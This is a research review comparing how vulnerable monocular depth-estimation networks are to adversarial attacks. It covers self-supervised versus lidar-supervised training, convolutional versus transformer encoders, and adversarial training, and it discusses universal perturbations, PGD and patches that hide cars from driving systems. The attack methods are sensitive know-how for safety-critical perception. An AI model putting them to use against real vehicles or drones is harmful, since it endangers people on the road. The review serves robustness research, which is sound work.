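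## Training on video compared with training on measured depth

No published study appears to have trained the same depth network twice on the same images, once with video reconstruction and once with measured depth, and then attacked both versions. The evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have attacked self-supervised and supervised networks separately, and one group has used different signals to make an already trained network more robust.

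### Why the signal might matter, and why it might not

The photometric loss rewards a self-supervised network for aligning fine texture. If a predicted depth is slightly wrong, the warped road or brickwork is misaligned by a pixel or two and the structural similarity term gets worse. A network trained this way might come to depend on faint pixel patterns, which small perturbations change.

However, the loss does the matching between two frames, and the depth network receives only one image. Like a supervised network, it has to rely on the cues in that image. Experiments by van Dijk and de Croon suggest that MonoDepth uses mostly coarse cues, such as an object's position in the image and a strong edge where it meets the ground. When Wong and colleagues used perturbations to rescale the output of Monodepth2, the perturbations were concentrated along object boundaries and on the road, which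 also suggests that edges matter more than fine texture. The smoothness term may contribute to this, since it penalizes jumps in depth less where the image has an edge.

On the other hand, lidar labels are sparse, so a supervised network has no target at most pixels, and an attacker might exploit the missing supervision. The photometric loss covers nearly the whole image, although it provides little information on blank walls.

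Self-supervised training on video also uses a pose network to estimate camera motion. Errors in depth and camera motion can partly cancel in the reconstructed image, so the depth network has a less definite target than one trained on measured depth. This might make its output easier for an attack to change.

The argument against any difference in vulnerability is that none of this machinery remains after training. In either case, the attacker faces a feed-forward network and needs only its gradients, which are clearly usable in both. With a perturbation budget of 0.02 (about 5 grey levels), Wong and colleagues could make the self-supervised Monodepth2 predict a whole scene as 10 percent closer, with an error of about 0.5 percent from that target. Zhang and colleagues changed a supervised network's estimate of a car's distance from 11.4 metres to as little as 4.4 or as much as 80.8.

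This argument shows only that both kinds of network have gradients an attacker can use. How far a perturbation of a given size moves the output depends on how large those gradients are, which depends on the weights that training produced. The training signal could therefore still affect how vulnerable a network is.

### Six self-supervised networks under the same attack

Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, attacked six self-supervised networks on KITTI. Five were trained on video (SfMLearner, DDVO, B2F, SCSFM and Monodepth2). The sixth, Monodepth1, was trained on stereo images and is the network van Dijk and de Croon call MonoDepth. The study is now mainly of historical interest because all six are old convolutional networks, but few other studies have tested so many self-supervised networks with the same procedure.

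Their main attack adds the same pattern to every image. They trained a small encoder-decoder network to turn random noise into a perturbation $\alpha$, which they scaled by a factor $\eta$ and added to the image:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \eta\,\alpha$$

Mathew and colleagues reported that attacking only the final output changed the depth map little, so they designed a loss that corrupts the features inside the network. Let $F_l^{\mathrm{org}}$ and $F_l^{\mathrm{att}}$ be the features at layer $l$ for the clean and the attacked image, and $F_l$ their product. The attacker minimizes

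$$L_{\mathrm{dfa}} = \sum_l W_l \, \log\bigl[\,1 + \mathbb{E}(F_l^2) - \mathbb{E}(F_l)^2\,\bigr]$$

where $W_l$ is a weight chosen by trial. The last two terms in the bracket are the variance of $F_l$. Minimizing it raises weak activations and lowers strong ones, so the features become flat and the head has little left to build a depth map from. The sum runs over all convolutional layers except the first few. Mathew and colleagues optimized the pattern on more than 45,000 KITTI frames, and used the same loss to make square patches that covered from 0.5 to 2 percent of the image and worked at any position and in four rotations.

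The table gives clean RMSE in metres and the percentage by which each white-box attack raised the error. The feature attack and FGSM both used $\eta = 0.1$, and the patch is the largest, at 100 by 100 pixels.

| Network | Clean RMSE | Feature attack, RMSE | FGSM, RMSE | Patch, RMSE | Patch, AbsRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SfMLearner | 6.17 | 65% | 21% | 50% | 34% |
| DDVO | 5.51 | 234% | 21% | 38% | 15% |
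| B2F | 5.16 | 98% | 25% | 28% | 25% |
| SCSFM | 5.23 | 88% | 13% | 54% | 59% |
| Monodepth1 | 5.20 | 132% | 26% | 37% | 30% |
| Monodepth2 | 4.91 | 176% | 40% | 26% | 35% |

These percentages are calculated from the errors that Mathew and colleagues report. Their paper gives 75 percent for SfMLearner under the feature attack and 45 percent for DDVO under the patch attack, but neither figure matches its RMSE values.

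DDVO and SfMLearner both learned from video, yet the rise for DDVO is more than three times as large, whichever figure is used for SfMLearner. Because gaps of that size occur between networks that both learn from video, a threefold gap between one self-supervised network and one supervised network would be no evidence about the effect of the training signal.

In the table, the ranking of the six networks changes with the attack and the error metric. Monodepth2 has the best clean RMSE but is second worst under the feature attack. The largest patch affects it least of the six in RMSE, but more than any network except SCSFM in AbsRel. Far points dominate RMSE, so the patch probably disturbed mostly Monodepth2's estimates for near points. DDVO is by far the worst under the feature attack, ordinary under FGSM, and the least affected by the patch in AbsRel.

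The errors also depend on the attack strength, $\eta$. At $\eta = 0.01$ the universal pattern raised no network's RMSE by more than 3 percent, but at 0.05 it raised RMSE by 25 to 101 percent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\eta = 0.1$ allows changes of about 25 grey levels, which is large for an attack meant to be invisible.

The feature loss may also have been unnecessary. The evidence that attacks on the output are weak comes from FGSM, which takes a single step. Later researchers used ordinary PGD on the output to move objects in Monodepth2's depth predictions by more than 10 metres. Since the feature loss does not target depth error directly, a network in this table may look robust only because the loss was poorly suited to attacking it.

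Monodepth1 allows a rough test of the pose-network argument because it learned from stereo pairs with a known distance between the cameras and so needed no pose network. If joint training with a pose network were a major cause of vulnerability, Monodepth1 should be among the least affected. Under the feature attack, three video-trained networks were less affected than Monodepth1 and two were more affected. The networks also differ in other ways, so this comparison could miss a small effect of pose training, but a large one is unlikely.

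### Early attacks on supervised networks

In *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks*, Hu and Okatani (2019) attacked a supervised network with a ResNet-50 encoder on the indoor dataset NYU Depth v2. Ten steps of iterative FGSM with a budget of 0.1 raised its RMSE from 0.555 to 1.792 metres and lowered its threshold accuracy from 0.843 to 0.161. A single FGSM step with the same budget raised RMSE to only 1.139 metres.

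Hu and Okatani filled in the missing pixels of the depth maps before training, so their network had a target at every pixel. The network was still easy to attack, which means a network can be vulnerable without being trained on sparse labels. Sparse labels might make the vulnerability worse, but testing this would require training the same network on both full and thinned-out labels.

Hu and Okatani also tested which pixels the attack works through, using a second network to predict which pixels matter for estimating depth and masking out the rest. With a mask computed from the clean image, the RMSE under the ten-step attack was 0.706 metres, against 0.683 for clean images with a mask. The attack had therefore worked mostly through pixels the depth network did not need. This looks different from the attacks on Monodepth2, whose perturbations were concentrated along object boundaries, but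 one network was given images of rooms and the other images of streets, and the attackers had different goals.

The mask is an unreliable defence. When Hu and Okatani attacked the depth network and an ordinary mask network together, a single FGSM step brought the RMSE back to 1.108 metres. They also trained the depth network on attacked images, which reduced its RMSE under attack to 0.677 metres. But they had computed those attacks on the original network, so the result gives little evidence of how the retrained network would perform against an attacker with access to it.

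Zhang and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison, but only within supervised training. Their four networks shared a decoder design, a dataset (KITTI) and a training schedule, but had different encoders. Their attacks used a budget of 16 grey levels and 20 steps.

| Encoder | Clean RMSE (metres) | After FGSM | After iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.22 | 11.54 | 35.05 |
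| VGG-16 | 4.42 | 11.50 | 37.40 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.17 | 11.58 | 42.27 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.70 | 12.54 | 25.25 |

Here too the ranking depends on the attack. ResNet-101 has the highest error after one step and the lowest after 20. It may be harder to attack, or 20 steps may have been too few for so deep a network. Zhang and colleagues noted that the most accurate network, ResNet-50, was also the most fragile, in line with an earlier claim about classifiers. Among the six self-supervised networks, Monodepth2 and SfMLearner fit that pattern, but DDVO does not, since it is the second least accurate and the most affected.

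### Why the two sets of numbers cannot be compared

The headline figures for supervised and self-supervised networks come from different kinds of attack, so the gap between them is not good evidence that supervised networks are far more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues raised the RMSE of supervised networks about tenfold in the worst case, with attacks optimized for each image separately, directly on depth error. Mathew and colleagues raised the RMSE of self-supervised networks 3.3-fold with one pattern for all images.

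Zhang and colleagues also computed universal perturbations for three of their encoders. The strongest version that used depth alone raised RMSE by 70 to 74 percent, and the version that also attacked a segmentation network raised it by 94 to 134 percent. Both ranges lie within the 65 to 234 percent that Mathew and colleagues found, so the apparent gap between the two kinds of network disappears when the attacks are similar in type.

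That overlap isn't evidence that the two kinds of network are equally vulnerable either. The budgets, losses and encoders differ. The supervised networks output depth in metres, while the output of video-trained networks has to be rescaled before scoring, which hides any change the attack makes to overall scale. The ground-truth depth probably differs too, because Zhang and colleagues scored against lidar accumulated over several frames, whereas self-supervised networks are usually scored against sparser single scans. Hu and Okatani's figures are even less comparable because they come from indoor scenes, which are only a few metres deep.

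Wong and colleagues attacked both kinds of network with the same method but on different datasets, using KITTI for the stereo-trained Monodepth2 and NYU Depth v2 for the supervised VNL. Flipping the predicted depth map vertically was the hardest task they tried with Monodepth2. Even with the largest perturbation they allowed, the output still differed from the target by about 15 percent, and in failed cases parts of the cars remained at the bottom. With VNL, a vertical flip was easier than a horizontal one.

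Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data rather than the training signal, with good reason. When they gave Monodepth2 an upside-down street photograph, it still predicted that the lower half, now sky, was closer than the upper half. Nearly every KITTI image has near road at the bottom and distant scenery at the top, while indoor photographs have no such strong pattern. A network trained on KITTI with lidar would probably have learned the same pattern.

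Explanations based on only two networks are risky. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) reports that patches worked well on a network by Guo and colleagues but had a limited effect on one by Lee and colleagues, and suggests that the second network's greater complexity protected it. Any other difference between the two networks could explain the result equally well.

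### Making one network robust with different signals

The closest thing to a controlled test of the training signal comes from adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images so that it becomes harder to attack. In *Adversarial Training of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation Against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained Monodepth2 and DepthHints, a related self-supervised network, in this way. They kept the network and the attacks the same and changed what the network learned from.

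Their own method uses view synthesis. They paste a picture of a car into both images of a stereo pair, at positions that match a chosen distance and viewing angle. They perturb the car in one image and have the network predict depth from that image. They then use the predicted depth to reconstruct the clean version of the image from the other one. If the perturbation has made the car's predicted distance wrong, the reconstructed car is distorted and the photometric error rises. They train the network to reduce that error. The camera positions are known, so they don't use the pose network.

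In the supervised alternative, the original network predicts depth for the clean image, and the network in training must produce the same depth, called a pseudo-label, for the attacked image. Cheng and colleagues also tried a version that uses true depth as the label. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2024), an extended study, repeats these comparisons and adds a version of view synthesis without pasted objects.

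The table shows results for Monodepth2 after training on perturbations that could change up to a tenth of the pixels by any amount. Each figure is the average shift, in metres, that an attack caused in the predicted depth of the pasted car.

| Attack | Original network | View synthesis | Pseudo-labels | True depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of pixels | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 1/5 of pixels | 8.83 | 0.34 | 1.59 | 0.98 |
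| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 2.53 | 2.44 |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 | 6.14 | 5.11 |

All three signals made the network much more robust, and view synthesis did best. It gave a smaller average shift than pseudo-labels in 29 of 32 comparisons, which covered both networks, two ways of generating the training perturbations and eight attacks. With either view synthesis or pseudo-labels, the mean absolute error on clean images rose only from 2.13 to 2.16 metres. Cheng and colleagues also tried contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give similar features for clean and attacked images. This raised the clean error by more than a metre and left the network slightly worse than the original under PGD at ε = 0.1.

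Training with true depth gave somewhat smaller shifts than training with pseudo-labels, but slightly fewer pixels stayed within 25 percent of their original depth. Cheng and colleagues call the two results similar and conclude that label quality is not what limits the supervised method.

This does not establish a general advantage of self-supervision. Both networks had originally learned by view synthesis, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the lead of view synthesis to its continuing the original training procedure. A fair test would also start from a lidar-trained network and see whether measured depth then did better. The loss also changes with the signal, since the supervised versions use squared error and view synthesis uses the photometric loss.

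The pasted car probably matters even more. The researchers placed it in both images according to the geometry, so view synthesis receives exact information about its distance, while pseudo-labels contain only the original network's estimate. In the true-depth version, the lidar scan has no car at that spot, and Cheng and colleagues do not explain what label they used there. If they kept the background's depth, the labels were wrong in the attacked area.

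Two further results fit this explanation. When Cheng and colleagues trained by view synthesis without pasted objects, the method's lead over pseudo-labels shrank from 36–73 percent to 13–18 percent. The pseudo-label network still had the benefit of pasted objects, so view synthesis probably keeps some real advantage. The lead was also largest on the black SUV used in training, at 74 percent, compared with 16–46 percent on three other cars and a traffic barrier.

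The white-box figures are also not quite the worst case. Attacks computed on the pseudo-label network shifted the view-synthesis network's depth estimates by 0.29 metres on average, compared with 0.25 metres for attacks computed on the view-synthesis network itself. The difference is small and could be chance, but it may mean that the white-box search did not find the strongest attack.

### A comparison before any hardening

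KITTI contains video and lidar from the same drives, so a researcher could train Monodepth2's depth network once with each signal, from the same starting weights, and attack both. Without that experiment, the original networks in Cheng and colleagues' work are a partial substitute. DepthHints builds on Monodepth2 and adds depth suggestions from a stereo-matching algorithm during training, which act somewhat like depth labels alongside the photometric loss.

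Before hardening, seven of the eight attacks shifted DepthHints' depth estimates less than Monodepth2's, often about half as much. An attack on a tenth of the pixels changed the car's estimated distance by 3.19 metres in DepthHints and 6.08 in Monodepth2, and PGD at ε = 0.1 changed it by 6.44 and 11.68 metres respectively. The strongest PGD attack shifted DepthHints' estimates slightly more than Monodepth2's.

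This is weak evidence that depth labels help, because it rests on a single released model of each kind, and their training may have differed in other ways. The share of pixels that stayed within 25 percent of their original depth was also nearly the same for both networks under most of the attacks. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, for instance, it was 0.36 for DepthHints and 0.34 for Monodepth2. The attacks disturbed about as much of the car in DepthHints as in Monodepth2, but shifted its predicted depth less.

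## Convolutional networks compared with transformers

The comparison between architectures is fairer than the one between training signals, because Chawla and colleagues trained convolutional and transformer depth networks on the same videos with the same losses. Under attack, the transformers' errors rose less than the convolutional networks' errors. The difference was small for one encoder on KITTI and large elsewhere. But the attack was weak, and a later patch attack hid cars from a transformer as completely as from three convolutional networks.

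### How a local change spreads

In a convolutional layer, each output depends on a small window of the input, usually 3 by 3 positions. A change to one pixel affects only its neighbours in the first layer and spreads a little further in each later one. Encoders such as ResNet also shrink the image in stages, so a window in a late layer covers a large part of the original image.

The receptive field of a deep convolutional encoder, the area of the image that can influence one output, can be wider than the input image. Calculated from its layers, ResNet-101's receptive field is about 970 pixels wide, while Chawla and colleagues used KITTI images of 640 by 192 pixels. Researchers often attribute the fragility of convolutional networks to a limited receptive field, but this is not quite right for deep encoders. Nearby pixels do have much more influence than distant ones, because far more paths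 through the network connect them to the output.

In a self-attention layer, a change can cross the whole image in one step. Token $i$ has a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which the layer computes from the token's features. The output is a weighted average of all $n$ values:

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

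where $d$ is the length of a key. A 640-by-192 image cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives 480 tokens. If every token attends equally to all the others, a change to one value alters each output by only 1/480 of that change. The attack reaches the whole image, but in a very diluted form. *PatchGuard* (2025) argues along these lines that attention spread over many tokens is harder to attack than attention concentrated on a few, which resembles a small convolutional window. In its tests on brain scans, attacks did less damage to images on which the network spread its attention more widely.

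However, the weights $A_{ij}$ also depend on the image, and an attacker who controls a token controls its key. If all the scores (the terms inside the exponentials) start out equal, raising one token's score by 6.2 gives that token half of the attention, and raising it by 10.8 gives it 99 percent. If one altered key matches most of the queries, most of the 480 outputs become near copies of the attacker's value.

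Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) used this principle to build an attack in *Give Me Your Attention*. Patches covering 0.5 percent of the image lowered the accuracy of some transformer classifiers to zero. They also found that training makes the attack easier, because it makes the matrix that compares queries with keys amplify small changes. In the first layer, the matrix's largest singular value, which measures its strongest amplification, rose during training from 0.8 to 61 in a standard vision transformer and to 175 in DeiT-Base, the encoder that Chawla and colleagues started from.

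Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, directly measured how a patch's effect spreads in an image encoder with a single spatial self-attention layer at its narrowest point. Before that layer, less than 1 percent of the change a patch caused lay outside the patch's area. After the layer, the share was still below 1 percent for a random patch but was 71 percent for an optimized patch. Restoring either the clean attention weights or the clean values removed most of the spread, so the attack needed to change both. The encoder belongs to models that control robots, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement in a depth network.

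Dilution and hijacking can therefore happen in the same layer, depending on whether someone optimized the change to the input. A transformer might then resist noise and weak attacks better than a convolutional network but do worse against a strong attack. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports this pattern for image classifiers. Attention was mostly directed away from naturally corrupted image patches, and transformers handled these better than convolutional networks did. But attention shifted toward adversarial patches, and transformers were more vulnerable to these.

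### The same training with different encoders

Chawla and colleagues compared Monodepth2 with a ResNet-101 encoder against networks with a DeiT or Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT) encoder and a DPT-style head. DeiT keeps 480 tokens throughout, while PVT starts from smaller, overlapping patches and reduces the resolution in stages, much as a convolutional encoder does. All the networks started from ImageNet weights and trained for 20 epochs, and the attack results are averages over three training runs.

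Self-supervised training needs a pose network as well as a depth network, so there are two architectures to choose. *Transformers in Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Unknown Camera Intrinsics* (Varma, Chawla and colleagues, 2022) tests all four combinations of ResNet-101 and DeiT. The extended version of the study adds PVT. The table gives RMSE in metres on KITTI under PGD, with the budget ε in grey levels.

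| Depth encoder | Pose encoder | Clean | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-101 | 4.86 | 5.74 | 6.74 | 7.19 | 7.88 |
| ResNet-101 | DeiT | 4.81 | 5.60 | 6.47 | 6.89 | 7.79 |
| DeiT | ResNet-101 | 4.77 | 5.57 | 6.74 | 7.30 | 7.85 |
| DeiT | DeiT | 4.78 | 5.48 | 6.49 | 6.97 | 7.46 |
| PVT | PVT | 4.54 | 4.79 | 5.20 | 5.44 | 5.75 |

Changing only the depth encoder from ResNet-101 to DeiT had almost no benefit. With the pose network still convolutional, the error was the same as for the all-convolutional pair at ε = 4 and slightly higher at ε = 8. Changing both networks to DeiT lowered the error at ε = 16 by 0.42 metres.

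PVT was the most robust network in the table. Its error rose by 1.2 metres at ε = 16, compared with 2.7 for DeiT and 3.0 for ResNet-101, so the two transformers differed from each other much more than DeiT differed from the convolutional network. Chawla and colleagues attribute the robustness of transformers to their global view of the scene, and suggest that PVT does better still because its pyramid and overlapping patches preserve local continuity. But convolutional encoders also have a pyramid and overlapping windows, so if that explanation is right, much of PVT's advantage comes from features it shares with them.

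DeiT's advantage was larger on DDAD, a driving dataset from American and Japanese cities with depths of up to 250 metres. At ε = 16, RMSE rose from 13.3 to 22.4 metres for the convolutional network and from 13.2 to 18.4 for the transformer. The transformer's increase was 43 percent smaller than the convolutional network's, compared with 11 percent smaller on KITTI. The attack covered 11 of the 50 test sequences. Chawla and colleagues do not explain why the gap is wider on this dataset.

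They also ran targeted attacks on KITTI, designed to make each network predict a mirrored or upside-down version of its own depth map. For the horizontal flip, the RMSE averaged over budgets of 1, 2 and 4 grey levels was 7.91 metres for the convolutional pair and 7.39 for the DeiT pair. For the vertical flip, the averages were 7.35 and 6.80.

These gaps are sensitive to the training setup. When the networks also had to learn the camera's focal length and optical centre, the gap for the horizontal flip fell from 0.52 metres to 0.15 (7.64 against 7.49), although this does not change the depth encoder. The table of flip results gives averages without the spread between runs, so a gap of 0.15 metres could easily be due to chance.

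The pose network is not normally used after training, but it could affect robustness in two ways. A transformer pose network may improve the depth network's training. It may also give the attacker less useful gradients in the PGD attack, which uses the pose network's estimate of camera motion to compute the photometric loss. The flip attacks involve only the depth network. Chawla and colleagues report that the combination of transformer depth and pose networks was the most robust under those attacks too, which suggests that training accounts for at least part of the pose network's effect.

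### A weak attack on the wrong loss

The PGD attack had two weaknesses. It ran for very few steps, and it maximized the photometric training loss instead of depth error.

Each step moved a pixel by one grey level, and the number of steps was the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\,\epsilon$, rounded up. This gives 20 steps at ε = 16 and only 5 at ε = 4. At ε = 16, a pixel needs 16 of the 20 steps to reach the perturbation limit, which leaves few steps to correct a poor start.

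The choice of loss probably matters more. Photometric loss depends on where a pixel lands in the neighbouring frame, which hardly changes with depth for distant points. Suppose the camera moves forward by 1 metre and a point lies 100 pixels from the centre of the image. Doubling its predicted depth from 5 to 10 metres shifts its match in the next frame by about 14 pixels, while doubling it from 50 to 100 metres shifts the match by 1 pixel. An attacker trying to raise this loss therefore has little reason to disturb far points, although they dominate RMSE. The attacker can also raise the loss through image changes that make the reconstruction look wrong without affecting depth.

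Other results suggest that this attack left most of the possible damage undone. The flip attacks used the same small budgets and a similar number of steps, but computed their gradients from depth. On the convolutional pair, the horizontal flip, which was designed only to mirror the depth map, gave an average RMSE of 7.9 metres. PGD on the photometric loss, which was meant to do as much damage as possible, gave 6.2 metres at the same three budgets.

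Zhang and colleagues attacked a supervised ResNet-101 on KITTI with the same budget of 16 grey levels and the same 20 steps, but maximized depth error. RMSE reached 25.3 metres, compared with 7.9 in Chawla and colleagues' attack. Even a single-step attack reached 12.5. The two networks differ in training signal and head, and Chawla and colleagues rescaled each prediction before scoring it, which hides errors of overall scale. Still, the attack's loss is the most likely reason for a difference this large.

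Ordinary PGD may well be weaker against transformers than against convolutional networks, which would bias a comparison between them. Lovisotto and colleagues split the gradient of a self-attention layer into the part that flows through the values and the part that flows through the attention weights. In trained transformers, the second part was typically about 20 times smaller, because the softmax function is nearly flat once a few scores dominate. PGD therefore treats the attention weights as almost constant and mostly misses ways to redirect attention. Convolutional networks have no attention weights, so this problem does not affect them. Some of the transformers' measured advantage in robustness may come from PGD failing to find damaging perturbations.

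The comparison is also not fully controlled. The convolutional networks were trained with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, and the transformers with AdamW, a variant with a different form of weight decay, at $10^{-5}$. Length of training and regularization both affected robustness in the classifiers that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied, so the choice of optimizer could affect it here. The networks also differ in their heads and in size. The DeiT depth network has 183 million parameters, while a ResNet-101 encoder has a little over 40 million.

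### Masking and a different kind of convolution

Results for two more networks under the same PGD attack suggest that architecture matters less. Chawla, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2022), in *Image Masking for Robust Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, introduced MIMDepth, which is the DeiT network with one change to its training. During training, but not at test time, they replaced a quarter of the depth network's tokens for each image with a learned placeholder, and the network still had to predict depth for the whole image. They masked tokens in rectangular blocks because a network can fill in depth across scattered gaps from the immediate neighbours.

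At ε = 16, MIMDepth's RMSE was 5.82 metres, compared with 7.46 for the same architecture without masking. Its clean error was also slightly lower, at 4.76 metres instead of 4.78. Masking cut the rise in error from 2.7 metres to 1.1, while replacing ResNet-101 with DeiT had cut it only from 3.0 to 2.7.

The other network, PackNet, is convolutional and uses 3D convolutions to keep detail that ordinary downsampling discards. Its RMSE at ε = 16 was 6.94 metres, lower than that of the DeiT network without masking, and it also had the lower RMSE at every smaller budget. The two networks had almost the same clean error, so better clean accuracy does not explain the difference. At least under this attack, a transformer is not necessarily more robust than a convolutional network.

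Chawla, Jeeveswaran and colleagues think that masking trains the network to use more of the scene's context. A simpler possible explanation is that masking makes the network rely less on any one region. In either case, MIMDepth should be a good candidate for resisting patches, because they also corrupt one region and leave the rest intact.

### A patch on drone images

Ercolino, Devoto and colleagues (2023), in *On the robustness of vision transformers for in-flight monocular depth estimation*, report a much larger gap between architectures. They compared DPT-Hybrid with FCRN, a convolutional network, on Mid-Air, a synthetic dataset of low-altitude drone flights. Both were trained on the same 50,000 labelled images. The attack was a round patch, optimized separately for each network at random positions, sizes and angles to maximize AbsRel over the whole image.

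| Network | Depth cap | AbsRel, clean | AbsRel, attacked | Rise in AbsRel | Rise in RMSE | Fall in threshold accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCRN | 80 m | 0.18 | 0.54 | 196% | 77% | 16% |
| DPT-Hybrid | 80 m | 0.15 | 0.16 | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| FCRN | 1,000 m | 0.44 | 2.08 | 373% | 67% | 17% |
| DPT-Hybrid | 1,000 m | 0.23 | 0.25 | 6% | 5% | 6% |

On DPT-Hybrid, the patch spoiled depth estimates mainly in the area it covered. It visibly affected other areas only in images that were already hard, such as scenes full of fog or snow.

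The size of the gap depends heavily on the metric. With the 80-metre cap, AbsRel rose about twenty times as much for FCRN as for DPT-Hybrid, but threshold accuracy fell only three times as much. The patch pushed more of FCRN's pixels past the 25 percent limit, and by a much larger margin.

It is hard to credit this gap to self-attention. Before it saw any drone images, DPT-Hybrid had trained on about 1.4 million images with depth labels, while FCRN's encoder had trained only on ImageNet classification. DPT-Hybrid also has twice as many parameters, 123 million against 62.5 million. And it is only partly a transformer, since its first stage is a ResNet-50, like FCRN's encoder. If the patch exploited something that all ResNet-50 encoders share, it should have disturbed both networks. Either the weakness lies in FCRN's later layers, or DPT's extra training removed it, or the attention layers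 repaired the damage. The experiment cannot distinguish between these. (Each patch also had little effect on the other network.)

The attack on DPT-Hybrid may also have been poor. Ercolino and colleagues chose its settings by random search and reused them for FCRN, so the settings should not have favoured the attack on FCRN. But the best learning rate they found for the Adam optimizer was 500. Adam changes each value by roughly the learning rate at every step, and pixel values span at most 255. Unless they rescaled the patch without saying so, the optimization may have jumped between extremes instead of improving the patch gradually. It evidently worked well enough for FCRN, but more careful optimization might have found a better patch for DPT-Hybrid.

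### A patch that hides cars from a transformer

Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2024), in *SSAP*, attacked MIMDepth and three convolutional networks with a patch meant to alter a whole object. An object detector located the cars in the training images, and the optimizer placed the patch in the middle of each one, with random changes of size, angle and lighting. The loss measures how far the predicted depth is from the attacker's target, separately for pixels under the patch ($L_1$) and for the rest of the object ($L_2$), and combines them as

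$$L = L_1^2 + L_2$$

Guesmi and colleagues squared the first term so that the optimizer would prioritize pixels outside the patch. For 100 KITTI scenes, they rescaled each disparity map so that the farthest point is 0 and the nearest is 1. They then measured the mean error, which is the average change in disparity over the object, and the affected share, which is the fraction of the object's pixels whose disparity changed by more than 0.1.

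| Network | Architecture | Mean error | Affected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | Convolutional | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| DepthHints | Convolutional | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| ManyDepth | Convolutional | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| MIMDepth | Transformer | 0.59 | 0.99 |

MIMDepth, the most robust network under PGD on the photometric loss, has the largest error here. This is good evidence that neither attention nor masking protects a depth network against a well-designed patch, but not that transformers are more vulnerable. Once a car has vanished into the background, the error equals the car's clean disparity minus the background's and cannot grow further. Since 98 or 99 percent of the object is affected in every network, the remaining differences could come from how each network's clean map is scaled.

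The average error of 0.59 must come mostly from nearby cars. If the nearest visible point is at 5 metres and the farthest is sky, a car at 90 metres has a rescaled disparity of about 0.06, which cannot fall by 0.59. Guesmi and colleagues therefore misinterpret the error when they treat it as a 59 percent increase in distance, which would make a car 90 metres away appear to be 143 metres away. The exact values also deserve some caution. For Monodepth2, the same table lists a mean squared error of 0.49, which is surprisingly close to the mean error of 0.55, since squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it much smaller unless it is near 0 or 1.

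The loss design mattered more than the choice of network. On Monodepth2, a patch optimized with the $L_1$ term alone caused a mean error of 0.24 and affected 53 percent of the car. With the full loss, the figures rose to 0.55 and 99 percent. An older patch design that Guesmi and colleagues reproduced affected only 26 percent of the car.

### Reconciling the results

The drone patch and SSAP had different goals, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The drone patch could appear anywhere in the image and was meant to raise the average error across it. SSAP always sat on the object it was meant to hide, and Guesmi and colleagues evaluated it only on that object. A transformer could miss a car completely with little change in its average error over the image. The networks also differ, since DPT-Hybrid had far more depth training than MIMDepth and has a convolutional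 first stage. Testing SSAP on DPT-Hybrid and the drone patch on MIMDepth would be the obvious way to find out which difference matters, but nobody appears to have done either.

SSAP redirected attention without a special loss, using a suitable goal and 500 epochs of ordinary gradient steps. The small gradients that Lovisotto and colleagues found therefore hinder an attacker but are not a reliable defence. The simplest reading of all these results is that transformers do better than convolutional networks against attacks that are short or aimed at something other than the depth of interest, and that this advantage shrinks or disappears when the attack improves. The second claim is tentative because it rests on one patch study with one transformer.

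Research on semantic segmentation, which also makes a prediction for every pixel, supports the same conclusion. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports that transformers were often more robust than convolutional networks, although most attacks strongly changed the output of both. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) used a larger and stronger set of attacks to re-test networks that earlier researchers had reported to be robust. Most were far more sensitive than reported. Different networks were also vulnerable to different attacks, so a comparison based on a single attack can easily rank them incorrectly.

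More recent attacks have not settled whether convolutional networks or transformers are more vulnerable in depth estimation. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) disrupts a transformer encoder's attention by slightly changing the whole image rather than adding a patch, but it concerns object detectors. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) attacks VGGT, a large transformer that predicts depth and camera positions from several views. It is, by its own account, the first systematic study of such attacks on 3D foundation models. It focuses on a single transformer, so it cannot show whether a convolutional network would have been more robust.

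No published test appears to have used a strong attack on convolutional and transformer depth networks trained the same way. Chawla and colleagues have released their code, which already covers most of the work for such a test. A researcher could retrain the ResNet-101, DeiT and PVT networks and attack log depth directly, using hundreds of steps and several random starts. For the transformers, the attack should also include a loss on the attention scores. If PVT's error still rose less than half as much as ResNet-101's, as it did on KITTI at ε = 16, the evidence that architecture itself affects robustness would be much stronger.

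## Large pretrained encoders and model size

In the few published tests, larger encoders and more pretraining have not made depth prediction clearly harder to attack. A DINOv2 encoder with four times as many parameters as a smaller one did slightly worse against an attack on depth and somewhat better against attacks on its features. Nearly all this evidence comes from small depth heads attached to DINOv2, not from complete foundation models such as Depth Anything V2.

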